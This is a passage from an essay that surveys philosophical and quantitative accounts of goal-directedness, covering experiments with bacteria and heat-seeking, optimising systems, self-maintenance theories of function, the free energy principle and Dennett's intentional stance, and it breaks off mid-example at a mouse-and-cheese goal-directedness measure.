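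Lee and McShea first applied these measures to films of *E. coli* in a narrow channel, where a chemical that attracts the bacteria became steadily more concentrated toward one end. The films recorded each bacterium's position every half-second. In one band near the middle of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves, or 52.3 per cent, went up the gradient. Random moves would have a 50 per cent chance of going up, so recovery is 0.045. The bias is slight, but 26,303 tosses of a fair coin would almost never come out so uneven.

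The other subject was a person looking for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. In each of 40 trials, the person started at the centre of a grid on the plate and moved one finger along the lines, between points about 2.5 centimetres apart, until it reached the source. On average, the person began to feel the heat about four points away. At a distance of three to four points, 85 of 120 moves (71 per cent) were toward the source, compared with 44 per cent expected by chance, so recovery was 0.48. At eight to nine points, it was 0.09.

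| | Recovery | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | About 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.71 or 0.50, depending on the finish line |
| Person | Between 0.09 and 0.48 at distances of up to 12 points | 0.18 |

Lee and McShea warn against comparing the species, because the tasks were so different. But they conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree, and that recovery and plasticity are partly independent, since the bacteria scored low on one and high on the other while the person did the reverse. That evidence is weak if the two experiments aren't comparable. They give a better reason with their example of someone who nearly always moves closer to a goal, but in such fine zigzags that the route is very long.

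The measures can't identify a system's goal, because the experimenter has to supply it. The bacteria can't digest the chemical, so a tendency to swim toward it is equally good evidence that their goal is the chemical itself and that their goal is food, which the chemical resembles to them. To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea chose an arbitrary finish line across the channel and used only the bacteria that reached it. The bacteria scored 0.71 with that line as the goal, though they could not have known it was there.

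The measures don't exclude the ball either. If the bowl were full of thick syrup, the ball would creep straight down the side without overshooting and score a perfect 1 for both recovery and plasticity. Lee and McShea accept that their numbers don't show whether a system is goal-directed.

### Guidance from outside

McShea has also proposed an explanation of how systems come to have these two properties. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) describes a version in which a goal-directed entity moves inside a larger *field* that guides it. For the torpedo, the field is the sound that spreads out from the ship. Wherever the torpedo strays, the sound turns it back, so it recovers. The torpedo can also start from anywhere within range of the sound, which gives it plasticity.

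The field doesn't have to come from the goal. A dung beetle needs to roll its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal it, and at night it uses the Milky Way to correct its course. An embryo makes its own fields. Its cells release substances that are more concentrated in some regions than others, and these differences guide the cells' development. In an early fruit fly embryo, for example, they guide how the body divides into segments and determine where the head will be. McShea and Babcock argue that a cell's genes couldn't do this alone, because they carry no information about where in the embryo the cell is.

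Gravity seems to guide the ball in the bowl in much the same way, and field theory would also count many evolutionary trends as goal-directed. In *Living systems are targeted*, García-Valdecasas (2025) objects that field theory treats too many physical processes as teleological. He distinguishes "terminal" processes, which follow the general tendency toward greater disorder, from "targeted" ones, which use that tendency to stay away from equilibrium. Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) had already drawn a similar distinction in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*.

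A cup of coffee cools to room temperature no matter how hot it starts, and if someone reheats it, it cools again. The coffee therefore has both plasticity and recovery, but it is only approaching equilibrium with the room. A mouse in the same room, however, uses energy from its food to stay warmer than the air. García-Valdecasas adds that living things produce their own sources of guidance, and he doubts that field theory can account for this.

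Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, answer part of this charge by separating goal-directedness from self-directedness. They say that something's degree of agency depends on how many fields it has inside it and how deeply they are nested. They can therefore agree that a mouse directs itself and a ball doesn't, while still calling both goal-directed. This makes some of the disagreement verbal. But if "goal-directed" applies to cooling coffee, we learn very little about whether something has a purpose by calling it goal-directed.

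*Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* avoids the problem by considering only biological systems, which leaves out things like clay crystals. This is reasonable for biologists, but it doesn't explain why the crystals should be different. *Mind Everywhere* makes the opposite objection, that fields explain too little. It argues that only an account in terms of minds can adequately explain some recent experiments in which scientists manipulated electrically connected cells and tissues.

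### Flint's optimising systems

The same two properties appear in writing about computers. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from any of a large set of starting states, its *basin*, to a smaller set of *target* states, and continues to do so despite disturbances. Flint counts everything involved in the process as part of the system. For a house under construction, the system is the builders together with the bricks, and if someone knocked down a wall overnight, the builders would rebuild it the next day.

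Flint's simplest example is a program that calculates the square root of two by minimizing (*x*² − 2)². At each step it calculates the slope of this expression, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of the slope from *x*. If *x* starts at 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The estimates keep rising until they settle at about 1.414.

Suppose someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running. The slope there is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, and later estimates fall back to 1.414. This recovery is unusual, because changing a number while most programs are running would make no difference, produce a wrong answer or cause a crash.

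Some first estimates lie outside the basin, although Flint says that any number will work. From −1, the program goes to −1.414, the negative square root of two. From 30, it jumps to about −78, then to about 1,800, and never reaches either root. Like the machine that follows a light, it overcorrects and makes its error larger. This doesn't count against Flint's definition, since Flint holds that every basin has an edge.

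*Robustness* is Flint's term for how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how large they can be. A ball rolling down a valley will reach the bottom after a push, but not if someone builds a wall across its path. A robot with the task of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the wall. Flint therefore counts the ball alone as a weak optimising system, and the ball with the robot as a stronger one. Billiard balls don't count as an optimising system because, although they always come to rest, moving one while they are rolling changes where they stop.

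*Retargetability* is whether a tiny change to a system can give it a different target. Reversing one sign in the robot's program might make the robot take the ball to the top of the valley. Without a robot, no tiny change would redirect the ball, because someone would have to reshape the valley. A tree is in between, since making it grow leaves of a different shape would require altering the DNA in all its cells.

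Retargetability may separate the thermostat from the ball better than Nagel's independent variables do. A small turn of the thermostat's dial changes the temperature at which the room settles and leaves the rest of the heating system as it was. But retargetability can't be necessary for having a goal, because an animal wouldn't lose its goals if its brain became harder to alter.

A review published with Flint's essay points out that the phrase "despite disturbances" adds nothing to the definition. A system that reaches its target from anywhere in its basin will also reach it after a push that leaves it in the basin. Lee and McShea rely on the same reasoning when they measure recovery without pushing anything. The reviewer also complains that the definition leaves out learning, so it groups bacteria and runaway global warming with intelligent agents, which can pursue a goal in surroundings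 they didn't know about in advance.

### The bottle cap

In 2018 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that some definitions of optimisation would count a bottle cap as an optimiser. The cap keeps water molecules in the bottle, where they can be arranged in far fewer ways than if they could be anywhere in the room.

Flint replies that the bottle and its cap keep the water where it is but don't bring it there. The basin is no larger than the target, because water ends up in the bottle only if it started there. If someone took a molecule out, it would not go back in. Flint compares this to a rock on a beach, which remains a rock but has no tendency to become one, so merely persisting is not enough to pass this test.

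The reply works for a single rock but less well for a whole beach. Waves can turn many different mixtures of hard and soft rocks into a beach where nearly all the rocks are hard, and if someone tips soft stones onto it, the waves will wear those away too. The hard rocks also wear away eventually, but Flint allows us to apply the definition over a limited time. The beach therefore seems to be a weak optimising system, though hardly anyone would say its purpose is to be hard.

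Filan also asked whether the liver is an optimiser for making money, since a person can't earn money without a working one. Flint thinks the question has no answer, just as it makes no sense to ask which part of a planet and its star is doing the orbiting. The person and the economy together form an optimising system, and the liver is a necessary part of it. This seems right about goals, but it leaves open what the liver itself is for.

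### How improbable was the result?

Filan's examples challenged an earlier definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with an order of preference among possible outcomes and asks how often chance would produce one at least as good as the actual outcome. If all the outcomes are equally likely by chance, the measure is

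log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good) bits.

An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, and each further bit halves the probability of getting an equally good result by chance. The calculation has the same form as the one for functional information, but uses an order of preference instead of a chosen function.

Yudkowsky's measure depends only on the result, while Flint's definition depends on what the system would do if disturbed. Winning a lottery with a one-in-a-million ticket scores about 20 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, although nothing steered the draw. A second draw would almost certainly have a different winner, whereas the square-root program would give the same answer every time.

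We also have to choose what counts as chance. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, includes a default set of probabilities alongside the order of preference. Suppose a bowl has 1,024 places where a ball could be, and we prefer the lowest. The ball's arrival at the bottom scores 10 bits if the default is that it is equally likely to be in any of those places, but 0 bits if the default is what a ball in a bowl does when we leave it alone.

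The preference ranking matters even more. A deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so an outcome that only one order satisfies scores about 226 bits. If someone shuffles a deck, looks at the result, and then says it was the order they preferred, the shuffle scores 226 bits, but so would any other shuffle. The score would be meaningful if they had written down the order beforehand.

Yudkowsky discussed this problem using a string of 30 coin tosses. He argues that supposing a mind with a certain preference is worthwhile only if it shortens the total description of what we observe. Specifying a preference for an arbitrary order of the deck takes about 226 bits, as many as it saves. "Sorted by suit and then by rank" is a much shorter description, so a deck found in that order is good evidence that somebody sorted it, even if nobody announced the order in advance.

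A high score is not always evidence of an optimiser, either. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that if any optimiser at work would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of exactly 10 bits shows that there wasn't one and that the result may have been luck.

### When the goal is never reached

A goal is easier to recognise when the system reaches it, but plenty of goal-directed behaviour fails. Tugby discusses an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. Nothing the cat has done so far shows whether it is waiting for a mouse or for something else to eat.

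One possible solution is to say that the cat's goal is to catch a mouse if and only if it would catch one that appeared, giving chase if necessary. Tugby argues that defining goals by what would happen in other circumstances runs into the same trouble as defining *dispositions*, such as fragility or solubility, in that way.

C. B. Martin described a live wire attached to a machine that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if we tested it. Similarly, suppose a cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon as soon as one appeared, and the cat would then forget the mouse. The cat is waiting for a mouse until the salmon distracts it, even though it would never catch one.

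David Lewis tried to repair such definitions by requiring the thing to keep the relevant internal properties until the test is over. The cat, for example, would have to keep wanting the mouse. But interference can also come from outside. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, even if boron rods prevent it by absorbing radiation. Similarly, strange shadows might make a hawk miss its prey every time without changing the hawk.

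Under definitions like these, a system can also count as having a goal it doesn't have. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes such an irritating noise when struck that someone nearby would tear it apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, Scheffler's cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but that doesn't mean it is crouching there for cream.

It doesn't help to say that the cat would catch a mouse *unless some obstacle prevented it*. Nobody could list every possible obstacle. If an obstacle is anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, we have said only that the cat would catch it unless it didn't, which is equally true of an object with no purpose of its own, such as a doormat.

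These counterexamples weaken a definition more than they weaken a test. An experimenter who suspected that shadows were confusing the hawk could fly it on a cloudy day, and one who knew about the salmon could send the owner out of the room. The results would be evidence about the animal's goal, even if there is more to having that goal than behaving in those ways.

Tugby suggests an alternative to defining goal-directedness, without claiming that a successful definition is impossible. Goal-directedness may be a real property of some complex systems, a "power" that explains what they would do in different circumstances. A power, like a propensity, can exist without ever producing its effect, so the cat could have the goal of catching a mouse even if it never caught one. This view allows for failure, but it doesn't tell us which power the cat has. We would still have to put out a mouse and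 a bowl of cream, and if the cat went for both, we still wouldn't know why it had been crouching there.

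## Asking whether the outcome helps the system maintain itself

Some philosophers of biology base purpose on whether a system's own activity keeps it in existence. If it does, then in their view *persisting*, or continuing to exist, becomes an end for the system. A cat exists only as long as it keeps breathing, eating and replacing its tissues, and it will starve if it never catches anything. A ball goes on existing without doing anything, even if it never reaches the bottom of its bowl.

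### The heart and the rest of the body

Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno published the best-known version, the *organisational account*, in 2009. They proposed that a part of a system has a function if:

1. The part helps to maintain the system's organisation.
2. That organisation helps to produce and maintain the part.
3. The system has different parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

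The heart meets all three conditions. It pumps blood, which carries oxygen from the lungs and nutrients from the gut to the rest of the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the heart's own cells also need this oxygen and these nutrients, so its pumping keeps the heart alive along with the rest of the body. Mossio and his colleagues call this kind of mutual dependence *closure*.

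Their definition doesn't mention natural selection, so Swampman's heart would have a function as soon as it was keeping him alive, as would the energy-processing parts of a cell that chemists had assembled. The definition also excludes Boorse's example of the man whose obesity discourages him from exercising, because his obesity maintains itself without helping to maintain him.

In 2017 Mossio and Leonardo Bich applied the idea to whole organisms. An organism's activity helps bring about the conditions its existence depends on, and they argued that this makes those conditions the goal of the activity. On their view, an organism's goal is its own continuation. If they are right, this purpose is objective and belongs to the whole organism, whereas a selected effect gives a purpose only to a part.

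The account also suggests how something can be good for an organism regardless of what anyone thinks, which Bedau and Nguyen needed to explain. An organism's existence is *precarious*, because it will fall apart if it stops working, so there are things it needs to do. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain how this could produce norms for the parts. The liver and lungs can keep going only if the heart pumps at a suitable rate. The right rate for any process depends on the state of everything else. For example, someone who hasn't breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster than usual. We can therefore tell, without knowing about a heart's ancestors, that it is failing at something if it beats too slowly for the rest of the body.

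It is harder to explain how a part can fail completely. Someone with one dead kidney can live for decades with the other, and the body no longer relies on the dead one for anything. To say that the dead kidney has failed, we would have to compare what it does now with what it used to do or with what other kidneys do.

A sceptic could also accept these facts about what a body needs and still deny that they create norms. A body dies unless its heart pumps, but a waterfall also dries up unless rain falls. Defenders can reply that the waterfall does nothing to keep the rain falling, while the body keeps the heart supplied with blood. That is a difference, but the sceptic can still ask why a loop of causes should create a norm when a chain doesn't.

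### The candle flame

A candle flame does more to sustain itself than a waterfall does. Its heat melts wax, which climbs the wick and turns into vapour that burns. The hot gas rises, carrying away waste and drawing in fresh air, and the burning keeps the vapour hot enough to stay alight. The flame is also precarious, since one puff of air can put it out for good.

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno exclude the flame with their third condition. An animal's heart, lungs and gut do different jobs, but a flame has no parts that could have different functions in this way. This is a good reason to deny that parts of a flame have functions, but it doesn't settle whether the whole flame has a goal. If every system that maintains itself through its own activity has the goal of continuing, the flame seems to have the goal of burning.

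One answer is that organisms do more than maintain themselves. Barandiaran and Rama note that living systems produce their own components and actively separate themselves from their surroundings, for example by making a membrane. A flame makes neither its wax nor its wick. An animal can also change its behavior when its survival is at risk. If food runs short, it may search more widely or rest to save energy, but a flame about to run out of wax keeps burning what is left. Someone who relies on these differences has given up the claim that self-maintenance is enough for a goal, and has to say which of the additional abilities matters.

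### A trait that kills its owner

While mating, the male Australian redback spider somersaults onto the female's jaws, and she often eats him. Males that get eaten tend to fertilise more eggs. On the selected effects theory, the function of the somersault is to help the male father more young. But the somersault doesn't help maintain the male's organisation, so it seems to have no function on the organisational account.

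Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, think goal-directed activity must be able to go well or badly, but they don't think every goal has to extend the organism's own life. Their exception is self-sacrifice, which they suggest might serve a colony's survival. That would fit a honeybee that dies after stinging an intruder, but redback spiders don't live in colonies.

In 2011, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno extended their account to reproduction, arguing that it is another way of maintaining an organisation because offspring are organised in the same way as their parents. We can therefore treat parents and offspring as one larger self-maintaining system, which the somersault helps maintain. On this account the somersault still has a function, but it is harder to say that the spider's goal is its own continuation.

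Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued in 2016 that this extension turns the organisational account into a historical one. A male that has been eaten will never somersault again, so his somersault can't help to maintain itself. It can only help to bring about his sons' somersaults, just as his father's helped to bring about his. The somersault is then there because of what earlier somersaults did. This is Wright's definition applied to a type of trait, as in the selected effects theory.

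Mossio and Saborido replied that closure is a pattern of dependence that we can describe without saying when anything happened. On their view, spiders and somersaults depend on each other, whatever the history of either.

The account does need less history than the selected effects theory, as its proponents claim. If every male redback had always somersaulted, selection could not have favoured somersaulting over an alternative, but the dependence between generations could still exist. But nobody could establish this dependence by examining a single spider. The account also becomes less clear about Swampman. His heart has a function on his first day, but his sperm may not have one until he has children.

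### Counting the information that matters

Organisms maintain themselves partly by responding to their surroundings. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a three-step way to measure how much a system's existence depends on the information it has about its surroundings. They wanted a measure that didn't rely on a goal assigned by a scientist or on past selection, so that it would also apply to things like synthetic organisms.

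First, choose a system, its surroundings and a period of time, and define the system's *viability*, meaning its capacity to go on existing as the kind of system it is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy:

viability = Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each state that the system might be in at the end of the period. A system that is certain to be in one particular state has a viability of 0. One that is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states has a viability of −10 bits. The atoms of a living bacterium can be arranged in far fewer ways than the same atoms could be if the bacterium fell apart, so its viability is higher while it is alive.

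A second test is to scramble the match between the system and its surroundings, leave everything else as it was, and measure how far viability falls. If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to crumble within a year, so whatever information each rock carried about its old field did almost nothing to help it last. The same is true of hurricanes that we swap between similar stretches of warm sea for an hour, even though a hurricane, unlike a rock, needs a constant supply of energy. But if we swap birds that have stored food for the winter, they won't be able to find it, and more of them will die.

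Third, we scramble only part of the information and look for the smallest amount we can leave intact without changing the system's viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this amount *semantic information*.

They demonstrate the measure with a simulated agent in a row of five locations, with food equally likely to be at any of them. The agent starts in the middle, at location 3. It has exact information about where the food is, moves toward it, and eats when it is within one location of the food. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a high-entropy state that represents death.

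Picking out one of five equally likely locations takes log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information. Suppose we scramble all of this information, so that the agent heads for a random location. If the food is at 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat immediately. If the food is at one of the ends, which has a 40 per cent chance, the agent reaches it only if its random target is one of the two locations on the correct side of the middle. It misses the food with the other three, so its chance of starving is 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 per cent.

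Now suppose we scramble only the differences between locations 2, 3 and 4. The agent can still tell whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between, so it never starves. These three possibilities have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the remaining information is

0.2 log₂ 5 + 0.2 log₂ 5 + 0.6 log₂ (1/0.6) = 1.37 bits.

| What the agent can tell | Information | Chance of starving |
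|---|---|---|
| The exact location of the food | 2.32 bits | 0% |
| Whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between | 1.37 bits | 0% |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 24% |

Any further scrambling would put the agent at risk, so 1.37 of its 2.32 bits of information count as semantic. Another 1,000 bits about things that don't affect its survival would add nothing to that amount.

The measure allows for error. A mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it would survive longer without that information, so the information would have a negative value. But the male redback would also live longer if he couldn't find a female. If we measure his own viability, his information about her has a negative value, even though he is doing what his ancestors did successfully.

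Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses how to define viability. They respond that a definition of viability, unlike the goals scientists assign in particular cases, has to apply to any physical system, and that almost any goal requires continuing to exist. They also acknowledge a weakness of using entropy to measure viability. A system could keep its entropy low while turning into something else, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

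The result also depends on the period we choose. If we scrambled a thermostat's information about room temperature, the thermostat would probably still last the day. Over ten years, though, its owner might get tired of being cold and replace it, so the information would help it survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that we could detect agents automatically by looking for the systems and periods with the most semantic information. This search might pick out the thermostat, which lasts only because it serves somebody else's purpose.

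### The free energy principle

Rocks score almost nothing on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, but the *free energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston originated, covers rocks as well as people. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) explain that the principle describes what things must do *if* they exist, unlike theories about what things must do in order to exist.

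The argument begins with the definition of a thing as something with a boundary, called a *Markov blanket*. Once we know the state of the boundary, we can learn nothing more about the inside from the outside. A thing that lasts also has characteristic states, in which we are likely to find it. The *surprisal* of a state is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is its probability, so less probable states have a higher surprisal. We seldom find a living fish on dry land, so that state has a high surprisal for a fish.

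We can describe something that keeps returning to its characteristic states as avoiding surprisal. Because its inside and outside affect each other through the boundary, we can also treat its internal states as if they encoded probabilities for what is outside. *Variational free energy* is an upper limit on surprisal and is easier to calculate than surprisal itself. A system that reduces its free energy looks as if it were predicting its surroundings and acting to make its predictions come true.

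In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022) use "belief", a common word in this literature, to mean only a probability distribution. They apply the free energy principle even to stones, over a suitable length of time. Friston and colleagues call the principle almost tautological. If it holds for everything that persists, finding that it holds for a particular thing can't show that persisting is that thing's goal.

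### Does a steam-engine governor make predictions?

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, applied this approach to the Watt governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. The engine turns a spindle with two heavy balls hanging from it on arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens.

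Baltieri and colleagues described the governor as if it were an agent that observes the angle of its arms, ψ, and expects an angle of ψ₀. They assumed that its estimate settles at ψ₀ very quickly. Leaving out a constant, its free energy is then

*F* = ½π(ψ − ψ₀)²,

where π is the precision of the observation. The slope of *F* is π(ψ − ψ₀), so the agent can reduce *F* by acting against the error, and more strongly the larger the error is. They then set π equal to *k*/*I*, where *I* measures how hard it is to change the speed of the engine's flywheel and *k* relates the height of the balls to the engine's turning force. With a convenient choice for how actions affect the angle, they obtained

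rate of change of engine speed = −sin(ψ₀) × (*k*/*I*) × (ψ − ψ₀).

Engineers derive the same equation from ordinary mechanics for an engine close to its steady speed. In both derivations, the engine slows twice as quickly when the arms are 4 degrees too high as when they are 2 degrees too high.

Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the predictive model belongs to the observer. They think looking for it inside the governor would be a category mistake, because the model's uncertainties and the assumption about how quickly the estimate settles are not features of the machine. They also point out that we could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. We can't use the method to determine which half of the machine has a goal if it lets us assign the goal to either one.

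Having a model may still differ from being one. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) suggests that the governor is a model of its surroundings from an observer's point of view, whereas some brains may have models that they use to make predictions. On this view, we have reason to say that a system has a model if saying so leads to new, testable predictions.

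Defenders of the principle accept much of the criticism. In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) replied to a related paper by Bruineberg and others, who had objected to treating the boundaries in a scientist's model as real boundaries in the world. He answered that the principle is physics, not metaphysics, and is compatible with regarding all scientific models as useful fictions. Friston and colleagues compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which can be used to calculate a particular ball's path but not to learn how to throw one. Scientists can likewise use the free energy principle to model a particular animal, and then test that model. Ramstead and colleagues add that the principle cannot be used to distinguish living things from non-living ones.

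This is a reasonable defence of the principle as a tool for building models, but it gives up any claim to have found a purpose in the governor. An observer attributes "prediction" to the governor, just as an observer might attribute to a river an attempt to reach the sea. It is also hard to see why Friston and colleagues call the result a "physics of sentience" if the same mathematics applies to stones.

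### Anticipation and habit

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, object that probabilistic descriptions may fit pendulums, power grids and candles as well as organisms. They want to know which systems regenerate their own organisation, and they distinguish four conditions that other writers often run together:

- *Autonomy* is regenerating the structures that keep the system going.
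- *Goal-directedness* is a bias toward maintaining the system's viability.
- *Agency* also requires anticipation, so that the system adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in the light of possible futures.
- *Open-endedness* is the ability to change what the system's future viability will consist of.

Their argument for anticipation starts from the fact that an organism's structures act, decay and get replaced at different speeds. They hold that an organisation which maintains itself across these timescales already has a primitive form of anticipation.

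A squirrel that stores nuts in autumn is preparing for a shortage that hasn't begun. *E. coli* is a less obvious case, because it keeps swimming when the concentration of food has been rising, and this could be either anticipating food or just reacting to a past change. The proposal therefore needs a precise test for anticipation. López-Díaz and Gershenson offer signs that experimenters could look for, but describe them as provisional. They also separate having a goal from being an agent, so a system that didn't anticipate anything could still have its own continuation as a goal.

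Barandiaran and Rama want to explain goals that don't directly concern the body's survival. They start with habits, which can maintain themselves because repeating an action strengthens the connections in the nerves and muscles that make it easier to repeat. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject with norms of its own. But in a complex web of habits, each one depends on others and can help or harm the rest, so the web has its own conditions for survival. A cigarette after dinner might fit well into a smoker's web of habits while damaging the smoker's lungs.

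Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as temporary states that behaviour tends toward and that organise simpler movements. In their account, a goal-directed system must start an action in relation to a goal, and adjust the action or try another strategy if something interferes. It must also end the action appropriately, either by registering success and moving on or by giving up, unless the goal gives it reason to persist.

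Barandiaran and Rama apply these requirements to a mistake that babies make. A baby repeatedly finds a toy in one place, A, then watches someone hide it in another, B, but still reaches for A. They argue that the baby still meets their requirements, and that its mistake comes from poor coordination among its goals and habits. The baby can therefore be wrong by the standard of its own activity, regardless of what reaching did for its ancestors.

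A thermostat nearly meets the same requirements, because it starts the boiler, compensates for an open window and stops at the set temperature. But it has no web of habits to maintain, and unless its owner intervened, it would last just as long if the room stayed cold.

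## Comparing the goal description with simpler ones

A chess program has no body to maintain, and it goes on existing whether it wins or loses. Still, it is useful for anyone playing against it to assume that it is trying to win. The player needs to know only what a good move would be in the current position, not who wrote the program or how it works.

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*. We treat a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, work out what such an agent would do, and predict that the thing will do it. The alternatives are the *physical stance*, in which we predict from the laws of physics and the thing's composition, and the *design stance*, in which we predict by assuming that its parts do what they are for. If we throw a brick at someone, we can predict that they will duck, because they will see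 it and won't want to be hit. Nobody could make the same prediction by tracing the light into their eyes and the signals along their nerves.

### Real patterns

*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. This approach, the intentional stance, may seem to make having a goal a matter of convenience. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On one, having a belief is an objective fact about a person's insides, like having a virus. On the other, it is more like having style or talent. He wanted a position between the two, and he defended it by asking what makes a pattern real.

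Suppose a picture consists of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing them one by one takes 900 bits. If ten black dots always alternate with ten white ones, a short sentence can describe them all. If a random quarter of the dots have the wrong colour, we also have to specify the exceptions, which takes about 730 bits, so using the pattern still saves about 170. If half the dots are wrong, it saves nothing. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) held that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so a pattern can exist before anybody notices it. He also observed that the people who got rich from astrologers' patterns did so by selling them rather than by betting on them.

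His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. One simple rule determines each cell's next state from the present states of the cell and its eight neighbours. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of cells into a computer that plays chess against itself. An observer who applied the rule to every cell would predict the whole grid perfectly. One who recognised the chess player could predict its next move just by finding a good one, but would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might disrupt it.

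The goal description is therefore less accurate than the physical one, but far easier to use. On accuracy alone, no goal description could beat a complete physical one, so a fair comparison must be with goal-free descriptions that are about as short or as easy to use.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues for a stricter condition, that talk of goals is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. A hungry bear may dig, climb, fish or turn over a dustbin, and "it wants food" covers all of these. A thermostat only switches a boiler on and off, so a goal has much less to unify.

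### Turning the stance into a test

To use Dennett's idea on a disputed case, we can proceed as follows:

1. Before observing the system, name the candidate goal and the options open to the system.
2. Predict what something with that goal would do, allowing for mistakes.
3. Find the best prediction that does without a goal and is no more complicated.
4. See which prediction does better on new behaviour.

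Naming the goal beforehand keeps us from choosing one to fit the outcome. If we say in advance that a ball in a bowl seeks the lowest point, we correctly predict where it will stop. But we fail to predict that it will first roll past that point and up the other side, whereas with ordinary mechanics we can predict both.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses a thermostat as a borderline case. The rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple and predict much the same behaviour. The paper contrasts this with a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network only responds to each position, without searching ahead. But a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal of its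 behaviour.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. A *device*, in their terms, is something we describe by a rule from inputs to outputs. An *agent* is something we describe by a goal, together with the assumption that it usually takes the best action for reaching that goal. The same object can be described in both ways. If we initially consider the two descriptions equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

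probability of "agent" = *A* / (*A* + *D*),

where *A* is the probability that the agent models, averaged together, gave to the observed behaviour, and *D* is the same for the device models.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a simulated maze that contained four coloured balloons. Each agent model had one of the balloons as its goal and made mistakes at some rate. Each device model chose a move based on the triangle's last move and what was directly in front of it. There were 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which gives about 280 trillion possible rules before allowing for errors.

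| What the triangle did | Better description | How many times more probable it made the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 98,000 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The detour was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route because it was longer and led to a balloon that was hard to reach. An agent can therefore be inefficient and still be easier to predict from its goal.

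A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that it is tempting to say the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but think the temptation disappears once we know the simple rule. However, avoiding walls was not one of the four goals they tried, so the calculation showed only that the rule was a better description than wanting one of the balloons.

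The result for the random walk is also less informative than it looks, because "device" fit best only when the comparison did not include a separate model of pure chance. A model that gave each of the four moves a one-in-four chance would have made the walk about 20 times more probable than the device models did.

The choice of models mattered even more when the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back toward another. The device description did better by a factor of about a trillion if agents had to keep the same goal, but the agent description did better by a factor of about 700 trillion if agents could occasionally change goals. Two observers who made different assumptions about whether goals can change could therefore watch the same triangle and be almost certain of opposite answers.

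Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on what the observer already knows and can compute. An observer with unlimited time could describe any agent as a device that runs a planning program. The goal description could then be shorter only by about the length of that program. A human observer, who can't run the program by hand, gains much more from knowing the goal.

### Scoring a mouse

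*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares the goal description with chance instead. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it imperfectly pursues a goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way. We describe the candidate goal with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. Since a mouse might pursue cheese well or badly, we need a prediction for each level of success. MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so as not to assume anything about the mouse except its goal and its competence. For this mouse, the rule is

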